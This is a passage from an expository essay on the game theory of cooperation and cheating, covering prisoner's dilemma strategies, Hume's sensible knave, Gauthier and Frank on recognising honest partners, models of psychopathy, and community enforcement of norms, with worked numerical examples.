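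The simplest way for cooperation to break down is for unconditional cooperators to become common. In a town of tit-for-tat players nobody cheats, so a man who would never retaliate earns the same 30 as one who would. Selection therefore favors neither, and the share of unconditional cooperators drifts up or down by chance. A lone defector earns 50 from each unconditional cooperator and 14 from each tit-for-tat player. If c is the share of unconditional cooperators, the defector averages 14 + 36c, which is more than the honest people earn when c is above 4/9, or about 44%.

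*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) calls this kind of sequence an indirect invasion. A harmless mutant spreads first, which allows a second mutant to invade when it could not have done so before. In the paper's simulations, indirect invasions account for more than 80% of regime changes when the population is larger than 500.

Cooperation can also return by chance. In a town of 20 where everyone works with everyone else, three tit-for-tat players are enough to earn more than 17 constant defectors, and a few lucky imitations can produce those three. In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (2005), Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak simulated finite populations of constant defectors, tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators. They deducted a small amount from tit-for-tat players' earnings for the effort of keeping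 track of partners. The populations moved in a cycle: tit-for-tat players displaced defectors, unconditional cooperators displaced tit-for-tat players because they avoided the deduction, and defectors then displaced unconditional cooperators. Yet a population could spend nearly all its time close to all tit-for-tat, even though constant defection was the only strict equilibrium, meaning that anyone who abandoned it alone would earn less.

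García and Traulsen object that this choice of strategies favours cooperation, since two of the three cooperate with cooperators. In their own simulations, which leave out the cost, they added every other strategy that responds to the partner's last move. Cooperation then fell somewhat, though reciprocity still evolved. One added strategy, which most modellers would have left out as pointless, cooperates once and always defects afterwards. It could become as common as constant defection.

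Alexander Stewart, who studied these dynamics with Joshua Plotkin, attributes the turnover to complacency. He explains in PsyPost's *New take on game theory offers clues on why we cooperate* (2015) that when everybody cooperates, never punishing defectors does people no harm until defectors arrive. Cooperation still prevails much of the time in these models as long as the payoffs stay fixed. If players can also change how much effort they put into cooperating, cooperation may collapse, because the harder everyone else works, the more a slacker can rely on them and the more effort he saves.

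### Mistakes, and two ways to repair them

So far every player has done exactly what he intended. Real painters sometimes misread an instruction or run out of paint, and the partner sees only a bad wall. Between two tit-for-tat players, a single slip makes them take turns retaliating, and each averages 2.5 points a job instead of 3. This continues until another slip either restores cooperation or makes both skimp constantly. Over a very long partnership, the pair spend a quarter of their jobs in each of the four possible combinations of honest work and skimping, however rare the slips are, so each averages only 2.25 points a job.

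*Generous tit-for-tat* fixes this by sometimes forgiving an offence. If each partner forgives one offence in three, a slip leads to two retaliations on average before both cooperate again. But too much forgiveness rewards a man who alternates between skimping and making amends, because he sometimes avoids the 3 points he would lose by making amends. If g is the chance of forgiveness and w = 0.9, his expected loss is 2.7(1 − g). To deter him, this must be at least the 2 points he gains by skimping, so g can be no higher than about 26%. In partnerships that almost never end, the limit rises to one third.

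In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed how generosity can spread. They began with a random mixture of strategies that respond to the partner's last move. Defectors flourished at first by exploiting indiscriminate cooperators. Once those cooperators were gone, a small minority close to tit-for-tat began to do better than the defectors and displaced them. After that, a more forgiving strategy earned more than strict retaliation and replaced it.

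In 1993 the same two authors proposed *win-stay, lose-shift*. Its user repeats his last move if it earned him 5 or 3 points and changes it if it earned him 1 or 0. When one of two such partners skimps by mistake, he earns 5 and skimps again, while the other earns 0 and switches to skimping. Both then earn 1 and switch back, so they are cooperating again two jobs after the mistake. The strategy also stops the drift towards unconditional cooperation, because a user who skimps by mistake on a partner who never retaliates earns 5 and keeps skimping. It is therefore hardly an honest strategy, since it protects the town against cheats partly by exploiting the unconditional cooperators who would have let them in.

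Win-stay, lose-shift also has a weakness, because a player who uses it cooperates with a constant defector on every second job. With w at 0.9, he earns about 4.7 in a town of defectors, compared with 9 for tit-for-tat. A defector in a town of win-stay, lose-shift players earns about 31, while the residents earn 30. If the temptation T were 4 instead of 5, the defector would earn only about 26. Whether the strategy can keep defectors from spreading therefore depends on small differences in the payoff from cheating.

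Too much noise makes every kind of reciprocity fail, because players who can't tell a cheat from an unlucky partner don't know whom to retaliate against. *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010) reports simulations in which players inherited their decision rules. Players evolved to cooperate when they could predict their opponents well enough, and to defect when behavior was too inconsistent.

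### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson surprised the field with *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They found that a player who remembers only the last round can fix a relation between his own long-run income and his partner's, whatever the partner does. An *extortioner* uses this power to take the larger part of the gains from cooperation. In one of their examples his surplus over the 1 point of mutual defection is always three times his partner's surplus. He achieves this by working properly with the following probabilities:

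| What happened on the last job | Chance that he works properly on the next |
|---|---|
| Both worked properly | 11/13 |
| He worked properly, his partner skimped | 1/2 |
| He skimped, his partner worked properly | 7/26 |
| Both skimped | 0 |

If the extortioner's partner always works properly, the extortioner works properly on 7 jobs out of 11 and skimps on the other 4. He averages 3.73 points and his partner 1.91, so their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91. If the partner always skimps, both get 1. A partner who looks only at his own income therefore does best to cooperate fully, and the more he cooperates, the more the extortioner earns.

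This policy is perfect for an opportunist with a single compliant partner, but it works badly against someone less compliant. If two extortioners work together, each man's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. They end up skimping on every job for 1 point each. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also end up with 1 point each, because tit-for-tat keeps the two incomes equal in the long run. In a town of extortioners, even a man who always works properly earns more than his neighbours do from each other, 1.91 points against 1.

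Stewart and Plotkin studied the opposite policy in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). A *generous* player of their kind also fixes the relation between the two incomes, but measures it from the 3 points of mutual cooperation and takes the larger share of any shortfall himself. If his shortfall is always twice his partner's, the long-run averages per job are:

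| Partner of the generous player | The generous player earns | The partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another generous player | 3 | 3 |
| The extortioner above | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| A constant defector | 0.78 | 1.89 |

The generous man earns less than either of the cheats he works with. But a cheat who moves to a town of generous people earns 2.2 or 1.89 a job, while the residents earn 3 from each other, so anyone who copies the highest earners will copy the residents. Stewart and Plotkin found that in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies can replace the uncooperative members of Press and Dyson's class and resist replacement by other strategies. Population size matters because in a group of two or three, earning more than one's partner is almost the same as earning more than the average. When Knight and colleagues added the entries from an earlier tournament by Stewart and Plotkin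 to Axelrod's field, a strategy with exactly this ratio came first and tit-for-tat came fourth.

How people change their strategies also affects extortion, which has better prospects among calculating people than among imitators. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed five strategies on networks where each player deals only with his neighbours. When players copied more successful neighbours, extortion and unconditional cooperation always died out. When each player instead chose the strategy that would do best against his current neighbours, all five strategies could survive together, provided the temptation to defect was large or some players had many more neighbours than others. Extortioners also helped unconditional cooperators to survive in these networks.

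### Agents that judge their partners

All the strategies above respond only to moves, but people also consider the reasons behind them. Someone may refuse to help because he is selfish or because the other person cheated him last week. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that draws this distinction. Their "Bayesian Reciprocator" multiplies each other player's payoff by the probability that the player is the same kind of agent, then adds the result to its own payoff. It starts with a probability of one half and revises it after each action it observes.

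Suppose such an agent, Bob, can give up 1 point to give Alice 3. The gift is worth 3b − 1 to him, where b is the probability he assigns to her being a reciprocator like himself, so he gives if b is above one third. b starts at one half, so he gives at first. If 2.5% of actions are errors and Alice refuses to help him without provocation, b falls below 5% and he stops giving. But if Bob had just refused to help her, her refusal may be a fair response, so he does not condemn her as quickly, whereas tit-for-tat would treat the two refusals alike.

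Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had these reciprocators compete in populations of ten with selfish agents, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's equally. The costs and benefits differed in every interaction. Selfish agents were the most common in the long run when each pair met only once or twice, but reciprocators were the most common when pairs met three or more times. With nine meetings, reciprocators prevailed until nearly 30% of actions were errors. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also did better than tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay/lose-shift and the extortioners in nearly every setting tested, though constant defection still won when games were short and the benefit of cooperating barely exceeded its cost.

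These results favour honest agents over crude cheats, but the model's selfish agents simply chose whatever benefited them most in the current interaction. The model did not include patient opportunists, who would build trust by imitating reciprocators and then abuse it when a large enough prize came along.

In a second recent model, from Morozov and Feigel's *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), each individual's willingness to cooperate depends on whom it meets. Individuals don't need to infer motives or keep track of favours, but they must recognise the same opponents consistently over several encounters. In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Alexandre Morozov gives the payoffs as 10 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual cheating, and 20 and −10 when one player cheats the other. If every individual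 treats all others alike, the population collapses into universal cheating in about 500 generations. When individuals can be kind to one group and nasty to another, widespread cooperation can emerge.

The payoffs suggest why. Suppose a small group cooperates among themselves and cheats everyone else, in a population where all the others cheat. Its members lose nothing to outsiders, since mutual cheating brings 0, and gain 10 whenever they meet each other, so they do better than the rest from the start, however few they are. Tit-for-tat players have to pass the 6% threshold or cluster because each stranger can cheat them once before they learn how he plays.

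Cooperation in the model is neither certain nor permanent. AlphaGalileo's *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* describes two populations simulated over 2,000 generations, one that tipped into near-total cooperation and one that collapsed into selfishness. Morozov told Nautilus that a dominant group produces a long plateau, until a new mutant overthrows it after a chaotic transition. He also said that when many different groups treat an individual well, its descendants multiply very fast. Soon they mostly meet each other, and their society eventually collapses if they do not cooperate among themselves. Harrington's program similarly failed because its success used up the partners it depended on.

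Cheats win in the single game and in populations where each individual treats everybody alike. In an account from his university, Rutgers, Morozov says the game's lesson for the past 75 years has been that cheats eventually win, but Axelrod and Hamilton had already shown in 1981 how reciprocity could spread. The new finding is that cooperation can start without retaliation, as long as players recognise each other reliably. An outsider who could pass for a member of the cooperating group would earn 20 from each member he cheated, twice what the members earn from one another. Morozov said that players might try to deceive their opponents by hiding or blurring their identifying features, and he left that possibility to future research.

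## What changes when honest people can recognise one another

### Hume's sensible knave

Moral philosophers have long considered the outsider who passes for a member of a cooperating group. The Scottish philosopher David Hume called such a man a "sensible knave" in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). The knave accepts that no society could survive without respect for property, and that honesty is a good policy in general. But he sees that a carefully chosen theft or broken promise may add a great deal to his fortune without seriously harming society, so he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hobbes's warning to the Foole, that his allies would find out what he was, doesn't apply to the knave, because he cheats only when they won't find out.

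Hume admits that anyone who wants an answer to this reasoning will have trouble finding a convincing one. He offers three considerations. The first is that honest people care more about a clear conscience than about any profit. The second is that knaves who intend to cheat secretly and in moderation meet a temptation they can't resist, get caught, and lose everyone's trust for good. The third is that even a knave who is never caught has traded the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The first and third appeal to feelings that an opportunist lacks. The second concerns his income, but it applies to knaves who misjudge themselves, like the impulsive painter who loses a year's contract in the first week.

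Scholars still disagree about how much Hume's reply to the knave achieves. *Justice, Happiness, and the Sensible Knave* (2013) reads it as an argument about pleasure, based on the comfort and security of a life of modest wealth and study, and judges it incomplete. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) treats it as debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer. The philosopher Annette Baier defends him against David Gauthier, who took the knave's case to show that Hume's account leaves society without a moral foundation. She replies that people who aren't knaves have a different psychology, and that it is in their own true interest to go on abhorring secret dishonesty. She may well be right, but this doesn't answer the knave's question of whether the honest or the dishonest man ends up with more.

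### Gauthier's answer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to answer the knave in terms of self-interest. He argued that some bargains are open only to people who will keep them. As Darwall summarises the point, the theory that a person should always maximise his own utility is in a certain way self-defeating, because people who follow it are likely to end up with less utility than people who accept a duty to keep mutually beneficial agreements.

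Suppose the two painters work in turn, and the second starts only after the first has done his half properly. The second can now get 5 points by skimping or 3 by doing his share. A knave would skimp, but if the first painter could foresee that, he would have skimped too, and the knave would get only 1. A man who could be expected to keep his word even when going second would get an honest partner and 3 points. Gauthier called the knave a *straightforward maximiser* and the man who keeps his word a *constrained maximiser*. The constrained maximiser does his part only with people he expects to do theirs. Unlike the patient opportunist in a repeated game, though, he gives up 2 points even when no later job depends on it.

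All of this is easy if everyone's intentions are visible. Gauthier did not think they are, but people predict each other well enough to be what he called "translucent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public.

How translucent people need to be is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a knave for his own kind and gets cheated. In every other meeting both men skimp and earn 1. If r is the share of constrained maximisers in the town, then with the painters' payoffs they average 1 + 2pr − q(1 − r) and the knaves average 1 + 4qr. The constrained maximisers earn more when

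p/q > 3/2 + 1/(2r).

Even in a town where nearly everyone is honest, honest people must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be taken in by a knave. The ratio has to exceed 2.5 in a town that is half honest, and 6.5 in one that is a tenth honest. If the chance of recognition (p) is 0.8 and the chance of being taken in (q) is 0.2, honest people earn more than knaves once they make up more than a fifth of the town, a tipping point like the one for tit-for-tat. If the ratio is below 2, knaves earn more whatever the share of honest people.

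Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and examining limits on how translucent the players can be. He still found it defective as an account of what a rational person would choose. It arguably works only for one rational newcomer among people who follow simple rules without choosing them, but Gauthier wanted it to hold for a whole society of rational choosers.

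Another difficulty, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is why anyone should expect a player to carry out even a visible intention if he would benefit from ignoring it when the time comes to act. Transparent agents may do better if they can commit irrevocably to a rule instead of deciding afresh each time. The philosopher Peter Danielson explored this idea by writing computer programs that could read each other before they moved. His version of constrained maximisation cooperated with copies of itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defected against constant defectors. But a rival program, which cooperated only with partners whose cooperation depended on its own, did just as well against most opponents and better against unconditional cooperators, because it defected against them and got T instead of R. Visibility protects honest people who are selective about their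 partners, but it only makes indiscriminate cooperators easier to identify and exploit.

### Frank's model in three cases

A conscience that its owner cannot switch off would be an irrevocable rule of this kind. The economist Robert Frank (1987) asked in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* whether a selfish man would want one. A blush may give away a man's lie and greatly embarrass him at the time, but a reputation as a blusher benefits him in dealings that need trust. People in Frank's theory don't have to choose their feelings, because tastes that help them win trust can spread through the income they bring.

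Frank illustrates the idea with a joint venture that pays 4 to each of two cooperators and 2 to each of two defectors. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Let h be the share of cooperators.

In the first case, the two types look exactly alike, so people pair at random. Cooperators average 4h and defectors 2 + 4h, so the cooperators die out, as the honest painters did in the single game.

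In the second case, anyone can tell the types apart by sight. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, imagines defectors born with a letter D on their foreheads. Cooperators then work only with each other and earn 4, while defectors are left with each other, earn 2, and die out.

In the third case, the realistic one, people can find out whether a stranger is a cooperator, but checking takes time and trouble worth 1 point. A cooperator who checks is sure of a good partner and earns 4 − 1, or 3. One who doesn't check earns 4h on average, where h is the cooperators' share of the town. Checking is therefore worthwhile only while h is below 75%. Below that level, all the cooperators check, and they earn 3 while the defectors earn 2 from each other, so the cooperators' share grows. Above it, the cooperators stop checking, the defectors exploit them and earn more than 5, and the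 cooperators' share shrinks. The town therefore moves towards 75% cooperators from either side.

Both types earn the same when cooperators make up 75% of the population. At that share, a cooperator gets 3 points whether he checks or not. A defector gets 2 when cooperators check and 5 when they don't. If defectors averaged more than 3, they would multiply until cooperators became careful again, and if they averaged less, they would dwindle until cooperators relaxed. The share therefore stays at 75% only if cooperators check about two thirds of the time, which brings the defectors' average to 3 as well.

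Honest people and cheats do equally well in Frank's mixed town, but the society is worse to live in than a wholly honest one. Honest people get 1 point less than the 4 they would get if there were no cheats. Cheats get 1 point more than they would in a town of their own, and that gain comes entirely from having honest neighbours.

If checking takes c points from a cooperator's payoff, the share of cooperators in the town settles at 1 − c/4, which is 87.5% when c is 0.5 and 62.5% when c is 1.5. Once c exceeds 2, a cooperator who checks ends up with fewer points than defectors get from each other, and honesty disappears. Under Gauthier's condition, towns became either entirely honest or entirely dishonest, but Frank's town keeps both types because cooperators stop checking for cheats when cheats become rare.

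If defectors could easily copy the outward signs of honesty, such as blushing, they would, and the third case would turn back into the first. Frank's theory therefore needs signs that people cannot control, or that would leave a cheat worse off for faking them. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) doubts that people can reliably signal their dispositions through their faces or in any other way, and he regards Frank's and Gauthier's theories as two versions of an idea he believed had been discredited.

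### Is psychopathy a cheating strategy?

Frank's model suggests why a population might contain a lasting minority of people without a conscience. The psychologist Linda Mealey developed this idea in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995). She distinguished primary sociopaths, who inherit a lack of the social emotions that restrain other people, from secondary sociopaths, who turn to cheating in response to a disadvantaged environment. In her theory, the primary type lives by exploiting cooperators. It does well while it is rare, but as it becomes more common, its members meet more wary people and more people like themselves. Selection should therefore keep it rare in every society, while the number of secondary sociopaths should vary with social conditions.

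Frank's numbers don't fit psychopathy well. A quarter of the people in his town are defectors, but only about 1% of people are psychopaths under the strict definition. For defectors to make up only 1% of the town, the points lost by checking a stranger would have to fall to 0.04, a hundredth of what an honest partnership brings. It is hard to believe that judging character takes so little effort.

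Andrew Colman and Clare Wilson, in *Antisocial Personality Disorder* (1997), used a different game to explain why the disorder is uncommon but persistent. The game is Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The worst result comes when both players defect by driving straight on, so a player who knows that his opponent will defect does better to swerve. A mixture of defectors and cooperators is therefore stable, because defectors profit while they are rare and nearly everyone swerves for them, but crash into each other more often as they become common.

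With the usual letters for the payoffs, the share of defectors at which both types earn the same is

(T − R)/[(T − R) + (S − P)].

Suppose a defector gains 1 point by exploiting someone who gives way, and a crash is 49 points worse than giving way. The formula then gives a share of 1/50, or 2%. A model of this kind can therefore produce the low and steady share of antisocial people that Colman and Wilson set out to explain, if clashes between two such people are disastrous and each act of exploitation gains little. But nobody has measured these payoffs in the conditions in which humans evolved, and if a crash were only 9 points worse than giving way, the share would be 10%. The model's agreement with the surveys is only weak evidence for the theory, because a modeller can get almost any figure by adjusting the payoffs.

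The rarity of psychopaths does not show that selection favoured them. Many harmful conditions stay rare without benefiting anyone, because new mutations replace those that selection removes. Jonathan Goodman, who studies the evolution of cooperation, is sympathetic to the idea that psychopathic traits can be an advantage, but his article for The Conversation also includes other explanations. Psychopathy is almost certainly only partly genetic, and the same genes can have different effects in different circumstances. Some researchers think that very young children who receive no love or care become callous as a defence against trauma. Mealey's secondary type allows for something similar, but then researchers have to establish which psychopaths belong to which type before their numbers can count for or against the theory.

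Berluti and colleagues found that psychopathy scores in their survey follow a bell curve, as one would expect if many small influences added up. This also casts doubt on these models, because the sharp division they assume between two strategies would be more likely to leave a gap in the scores. Mealey's account would have better support if people high in psychopathy were found to have more children where they are rare than where they are common. Researchers have measured how many children such people have, but that alone would not settle the question.

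### If nobody can see who is honest

Frank's cooperators survive because they can find each other. Even without recognising each other, honest people may meet more often than they would by chance, for example because children learn their parents' habits and then work with their brothers or neighbours. Such non-random meetings allowed clusters of tit-for-tat players to get started among defectors, and they can support some honesty even between people who meet only once.

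In *Homo Moralis* (2013), the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked what preferences would evolve if nobody could observe anyone else's. In their theory, which they also discuss in the later essay *Morality*, preferences spread when the people who hold them do better materially, on average. Alger and Weibull allowed similar people to meet more often than they would at random, and measured this with an index of assortment, σ. For a very rare type, σ is the chance that one of its members meets another. It is 0 when people pair at random, and one half between brothers who each get their disposition from a randomly chosen parent.

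They found that selection favours a person who is partly selfish and partly moral. He gives some weight to his own income and the rest to what his income would be if his partner acted as he does. Calling the second weight κ, he chooses the act that gives him the most of

(1 − κ) × (what he earns) + κ × (what he would earn if both acted as he does).

A person with a κ of 0 is economic man, while one with a κ of 1 asks only what would happen if everyone did the same, a test that Alger and Weibull compare with Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. Their central result is that the stable degree of morality equals the degree of assortment (κ = σ). People with that κ resist any rare newcomers who would behave differently, and a population that behaves differently from them is open to invasion.

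The painters show where the equality comes from. A partly moral painter whose partner works properly values honest work at 3. He values skimping at 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, since he would earn 1 if both men skimped. He therefore works properly when κ is at least one half. A rare, amoral skimper in an otherwise honest town meets an honest partner with probability 1 − σ and another skimper with probability σ, so he earns 5 − 4σ on average. He does no better than the honest residents, who earn 3, when σ is at least one half. The two calculations have the same form because κ is the weight the moral painter gives to what would happen if his partner copied him, and σ is the probability that a rare skimper's partner also skimps.

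This partly moral man is not fully honest. If a special job raised the reward for cheating from 5 to 6, a man with κ at one half would value skimping at 3.5 and honest work at 3, so he would skimp. He also doesn't need any talent for reading faces. But where people mostly deal with strangers drawn at random from a large population, σ is close to 0, and in this model morality is then close to 0 too.

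### How well people can spot a defector

Gauthier's and Frank's arguments both depend on people being able to judge strangers fairly well. Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Students talked in groups of three for up to half an hour, then each played a single prisoner's dilemma in private with each of the other two and predicted what each would do. They cooperated in about 74% of their decisions. Players cooperated 81% of the time when their partner expected them to, and defected 57% of the time when their partner expected defection, more than twice the overall defection rate of 26%.

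In *We Can See Inside* (2016), Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay ran three further studies and reanalysed the data from all the replications they knew of. They confirmed that people who talk briefly to a stranger can predict his choice better than chance, even when he knows about the game beforehand and has a reason to deceive them. Meeting in person seems to help. In *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange* (2012), David DeSteno and colleagues found that strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices more accurately than strangers who had chatted over the internet, though both groups were about equally cooperative.

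The students' predictions in the 1993 experiment were better than chance, but barely more accurate than always predicting cooperation. They were right in about 76% of cases, and a student who always predicted cooperation would have been right in 74%. About 89% of the cooperators looked like cooperators to their partners, so two of them would have recognised each other about 79% of the time, while about 60% of the defectors passed as cooperators. If these two rates are taken as p and q in Gauthier's condition, their ratio is about 1.3, and constrained maximisers need a ratio of 2 even in a nearly honest town of painters. The comparison is rough, because the students were predicting one decision about a small sum, and someone who defects once in a laboratory may be honest in business.

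The same figures are more favourable to Frank's cooperators, who can turn a partner down. A student who played only with people he expected to cooperate would have cut his risk of meeting a defector from 26% to 19%. This reduction is worthwhile if it takes only a conversation he would have enjoyed anyway, but it falls far short of the certainty that a cooperator gets by giving up 1 point in Frank's example.

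In everyday life, people can also draw on years of acquaintance and the opinions of mutual friends, which the students lacked. Goodman argues in The Conversation that these protections weaken as societies grow. Hunters can trust a parent or sibling more easily than a stranger, who might steal the meat. Once groups became too large for everyone to know everyone else, people had to rely on signs that a stranger was likely to cooperate, and cheats could learn to fake them. He thinks faking a cooperative character gets easier as societies become more complex, and that this helps cheats whether they overcharge in a shop or run a multinational company.

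In Frank's model this amounts to a rise in the cost of checking, which increases the share of defectors and, past 2 points, leaves no honest people. Goodman goes further and holds that cheating while avoiding punishment is still the best strategy. That is true of a single act of cheating that nobody discovers, but Gauthier's knave can lose out without ever being caught, if people sense his character and keep him out of the best bargains. How often this happens is uncertain. In Goodman's own example, a person walking past a restaurant has to judge whether the kitchen is clean and whether the menu describes what is on the plate, and will probably never meet the cook, let alone talk to him for half an hour.

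## Who enforces the norms in a large society

### A nation of devils

A diner who cannot judge the cook can still rely on health inspectors and other customers' complaints. Large societies depend on such arrangements, which Immanuel Kant believed even opportunists could set up. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, Kant (1795) argued that a "race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent, although many people thought a republic would need a nation of angels. Each devil wants general laws because he needs them to survive, but secretly means to exempt himself. The constitution has to set these private intentions against each other, so that the devils behave in public as if they had none.

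Kant had been less hopeful eleven years earlier, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). He wrote that man needs a master to make him obey laws that bind everyone, but the master can come only from the human race, so he needs a master too. Kant thought a complete solution was impossible and that even an approximation would require citizens with enough good will to accept it. The devils have no good will, so they have to check one another. How well they do this depends on how many of them see an offence, who else hears of it, and who bears the burden of responding.

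### Why the two-person results do not carry over

Two opportunists in a long partnership can retaliate against each other, but in a large society a cheat can move on. His bad reputation may not follow him. On an online marketplace, for example, a trader can often close his account and return under a new name. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) describes one remedy, making newcomers accept poor terms until they have built up a record. A cheat who starts again then has to accept poor terms again, but honest newcomers have to accept them too.

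Most people also see very little of what others do. People in a fishing village may know that the fish stock is falling without knowing who took too much. They could all respond by no longer limiting their own catch, but this would punish the innocent along with the guilty and be a poor deterrent.

Suppose 1,000 painters all try to work properly, 5% of their walls turn out badly by accident, and the town can count the bad walls but cannot tell whose they are. If everyone stops cooperating whenever the count exceeds 50, cooperation breaks down in almost half of all rounds although nobody has cheated. Even then, one painter's wall determines whether the count exceeds the limit only about once in 17 rounds. If the limit is 75, false alarms nearly disappear, but his wall now makes the difference less than once in 6,000 rounds, so he can skimp with almost no risk. Wolitzky reports more generally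 that, under such collective punishment, the patience people need to cooperate rises so steeply with group size that he considers it implausible.

### Community enforcement among strangers

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that cooperation is possible in theory even if nobody recognises anybody. In its model, people meet a new partner at random in each round and know only what has happened to them. Everyone cooperates at first. A person who meets a defector then defects on all later partners, and each of those partners does the same. Defection spreads through the population until people defect on the original cheat too.

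Bad conduct spreads quickly because the number of defectors can as much as double each round. Starting from one cheat, the breakdown takes at least ten rounds to spread through a town of 1,000 and at least 20 to spread through a city of a million. A painter who skimps from the first day earns 5 on nearly every job until the breakdown reaches him, and about 1 a job after that. If skimping spreads at its average rate, he ends up behind an honest painter only when w is above about 0.93 in the town or 0.965 in the city, compared with 0.5 when he has a permanent partner who retaliates forever.

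The threat has to be credible as well. A man who has just met a cheat may prefer to keep working properly, because skimping would hasten a collapse that will hurt him too. In 1994 the economist Glenn Ellison solved this problem by making the punishment milder. In one version, everyone occasionally returns to cooperation at a public signal. This makes a breakdown just bad enough to deter people from starting one, while joining one that has begun is always worthwhile.

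Ellison's version survives occasional mistakes if they are rare enough for the size of the population, but not a few people who always defect. If the roughly 1% of people who are psychopaths skimped on every job, which real psychopaths do not, a town of 1,000 would have about ten constant skimpers, and cooperation would start to break down on the first day. Wolitzky and Takuo Sugaya proved that under any arrangement, average income falls close to that of mutual defection once an anonymous population is large enough, however small the share of constant defectors and however patient everyone else is.

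An opportunist in that town can skimp on every job, like the ten people who always do. The increase from ten to eleven looks like chance variation, so the others treat him almost as before and he gains on each job. Every other opportunist can reason the same way.

Recognising one's partners solves this problem if the same pairs meet often, because each pair can then play its own tit-for-tat. In a large population where any two people seldom meet, learning about everyone takes about as many rounds as there are people, and a punishment that far away deters nobody. Gossip is much faster. If partners can tell each other what they think of everyone else before each job, news of an offence spreads as quickly as bad conduct did in Kandori's model, but people can punish only the offender.

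Kandori's second result is that people can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community revises by fixed rules. But the label has to be accurate. When eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found strong evidence that sellers in 2006 and 2007 retaliated against buyers who left bad ratings. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers.

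Evidence from western Kenya suggests that information and social ties matter offline too. Miguel and Gugerty found that ethnically mixed areas had less money for primary schools and worse-maintained wells. School committee minutes there also recorded less pressure on parents who were behind on fees. Miguel and Gugerty argue that people can put pressure on members of their own group, whom they know and deal with regularly, but not on outsiders. The pattern fits this explanation, though mixed areas may also differ from others in ways besides ethnicity.

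### Who pays to punish

Even if everyone knows who cheated, someone has to punish him. Punishment benefits the whole community, but the punisher alone risks a quarrel or a lost customer, so each witness would prefer that someone else do it. Theorists call this a second-order dilemma because punishing cheats poses the same problem as cooperating in the first place.

Consider an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that m people witness an offence, that a share s of them punish it, and that each punisher takes d points from the offender. His expected loss is m × s × d, and a gain of g does not tempt him when

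m·s·d ≥ g.

Suppose a painter gains 2 points by skimping on an honest partner, ten people witness it, and each witness who punishes him takes away 1 point. He expects to lose 9.9 points if 99% of people punish, so he has good reason not to cheat, but only 0.1 points if 1% do, so he cheats. He breaks even when 20% punish. At 1%, deterring him would take 200 witnesses, or punishers who each took 20 points.

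The share s counts the people who punish cheats. It can differ from the share of honest people, since an honest man may still look away when a neighbour breaks his word. A town doesn't need 20% of its people to volunteer if it pays someone to punish. Suppose a guard catches half of all cheats and fines them 6 points each. A cheat then expects to lose 3 points, which is enough to deter him. If the guard keeps a third of each fine, he earns 2 points for each cheat he catches, which gives him a motive to look for them.

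From about 1200 to 1800, villages in Trentino, in the Italian Alps, used written charters to protect their common pastures. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, draws on Marco Casari's study of more than two hundred of these villages. Guards kept a third of the fines they imposed. The charters also banned the sale of grazing rights, which kept membership stable, and required villagers to attend meetings, which helped news circulate. Most fines fell on trespassers from outside, and few on villagers.

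But an opportunistic guard can make more than his third by taking a bribe. A cheat he has caught would rather pay him 3 points privately than 6 officially, and the guard would rather have 3 points than 2. If cheats anticipate this, their expected loss falls to 1.5 points and skimping becomes profitable again.

The community could instead punish witnesses who fail to punish. If a witness loses half a point by acting against a cheat, but his neighbours take 1 point from him when he lets an offence pass, he will act even if he has no interest in justice. His neighbours must expect the same treatment if they spare him, and so on without end. This arrangement is stable when everybody expects others to follow it, but so is one in which everybody expects nobody to act.

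| Who responds to the cheat | His expected loss | Does it outweigh a gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of witnesses, of their own accord | 9.9 | Yes |
| 1% of witnesses, of their own accord | 0.1 | No |
| A guard who catches half and fines them 6 | 3 | Yes |
| The same guard, who takes bribes of 3 | 1.5 | No |
| All witnesses, since they would suffer for doing nothing | 10 | Yes |

The last arrangement can also uphold a harmful rule. Guala notes that a group of aggressive moralists may stop a community from adopting a better practice merely because it differs from what they consider correct.

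### Policing the police

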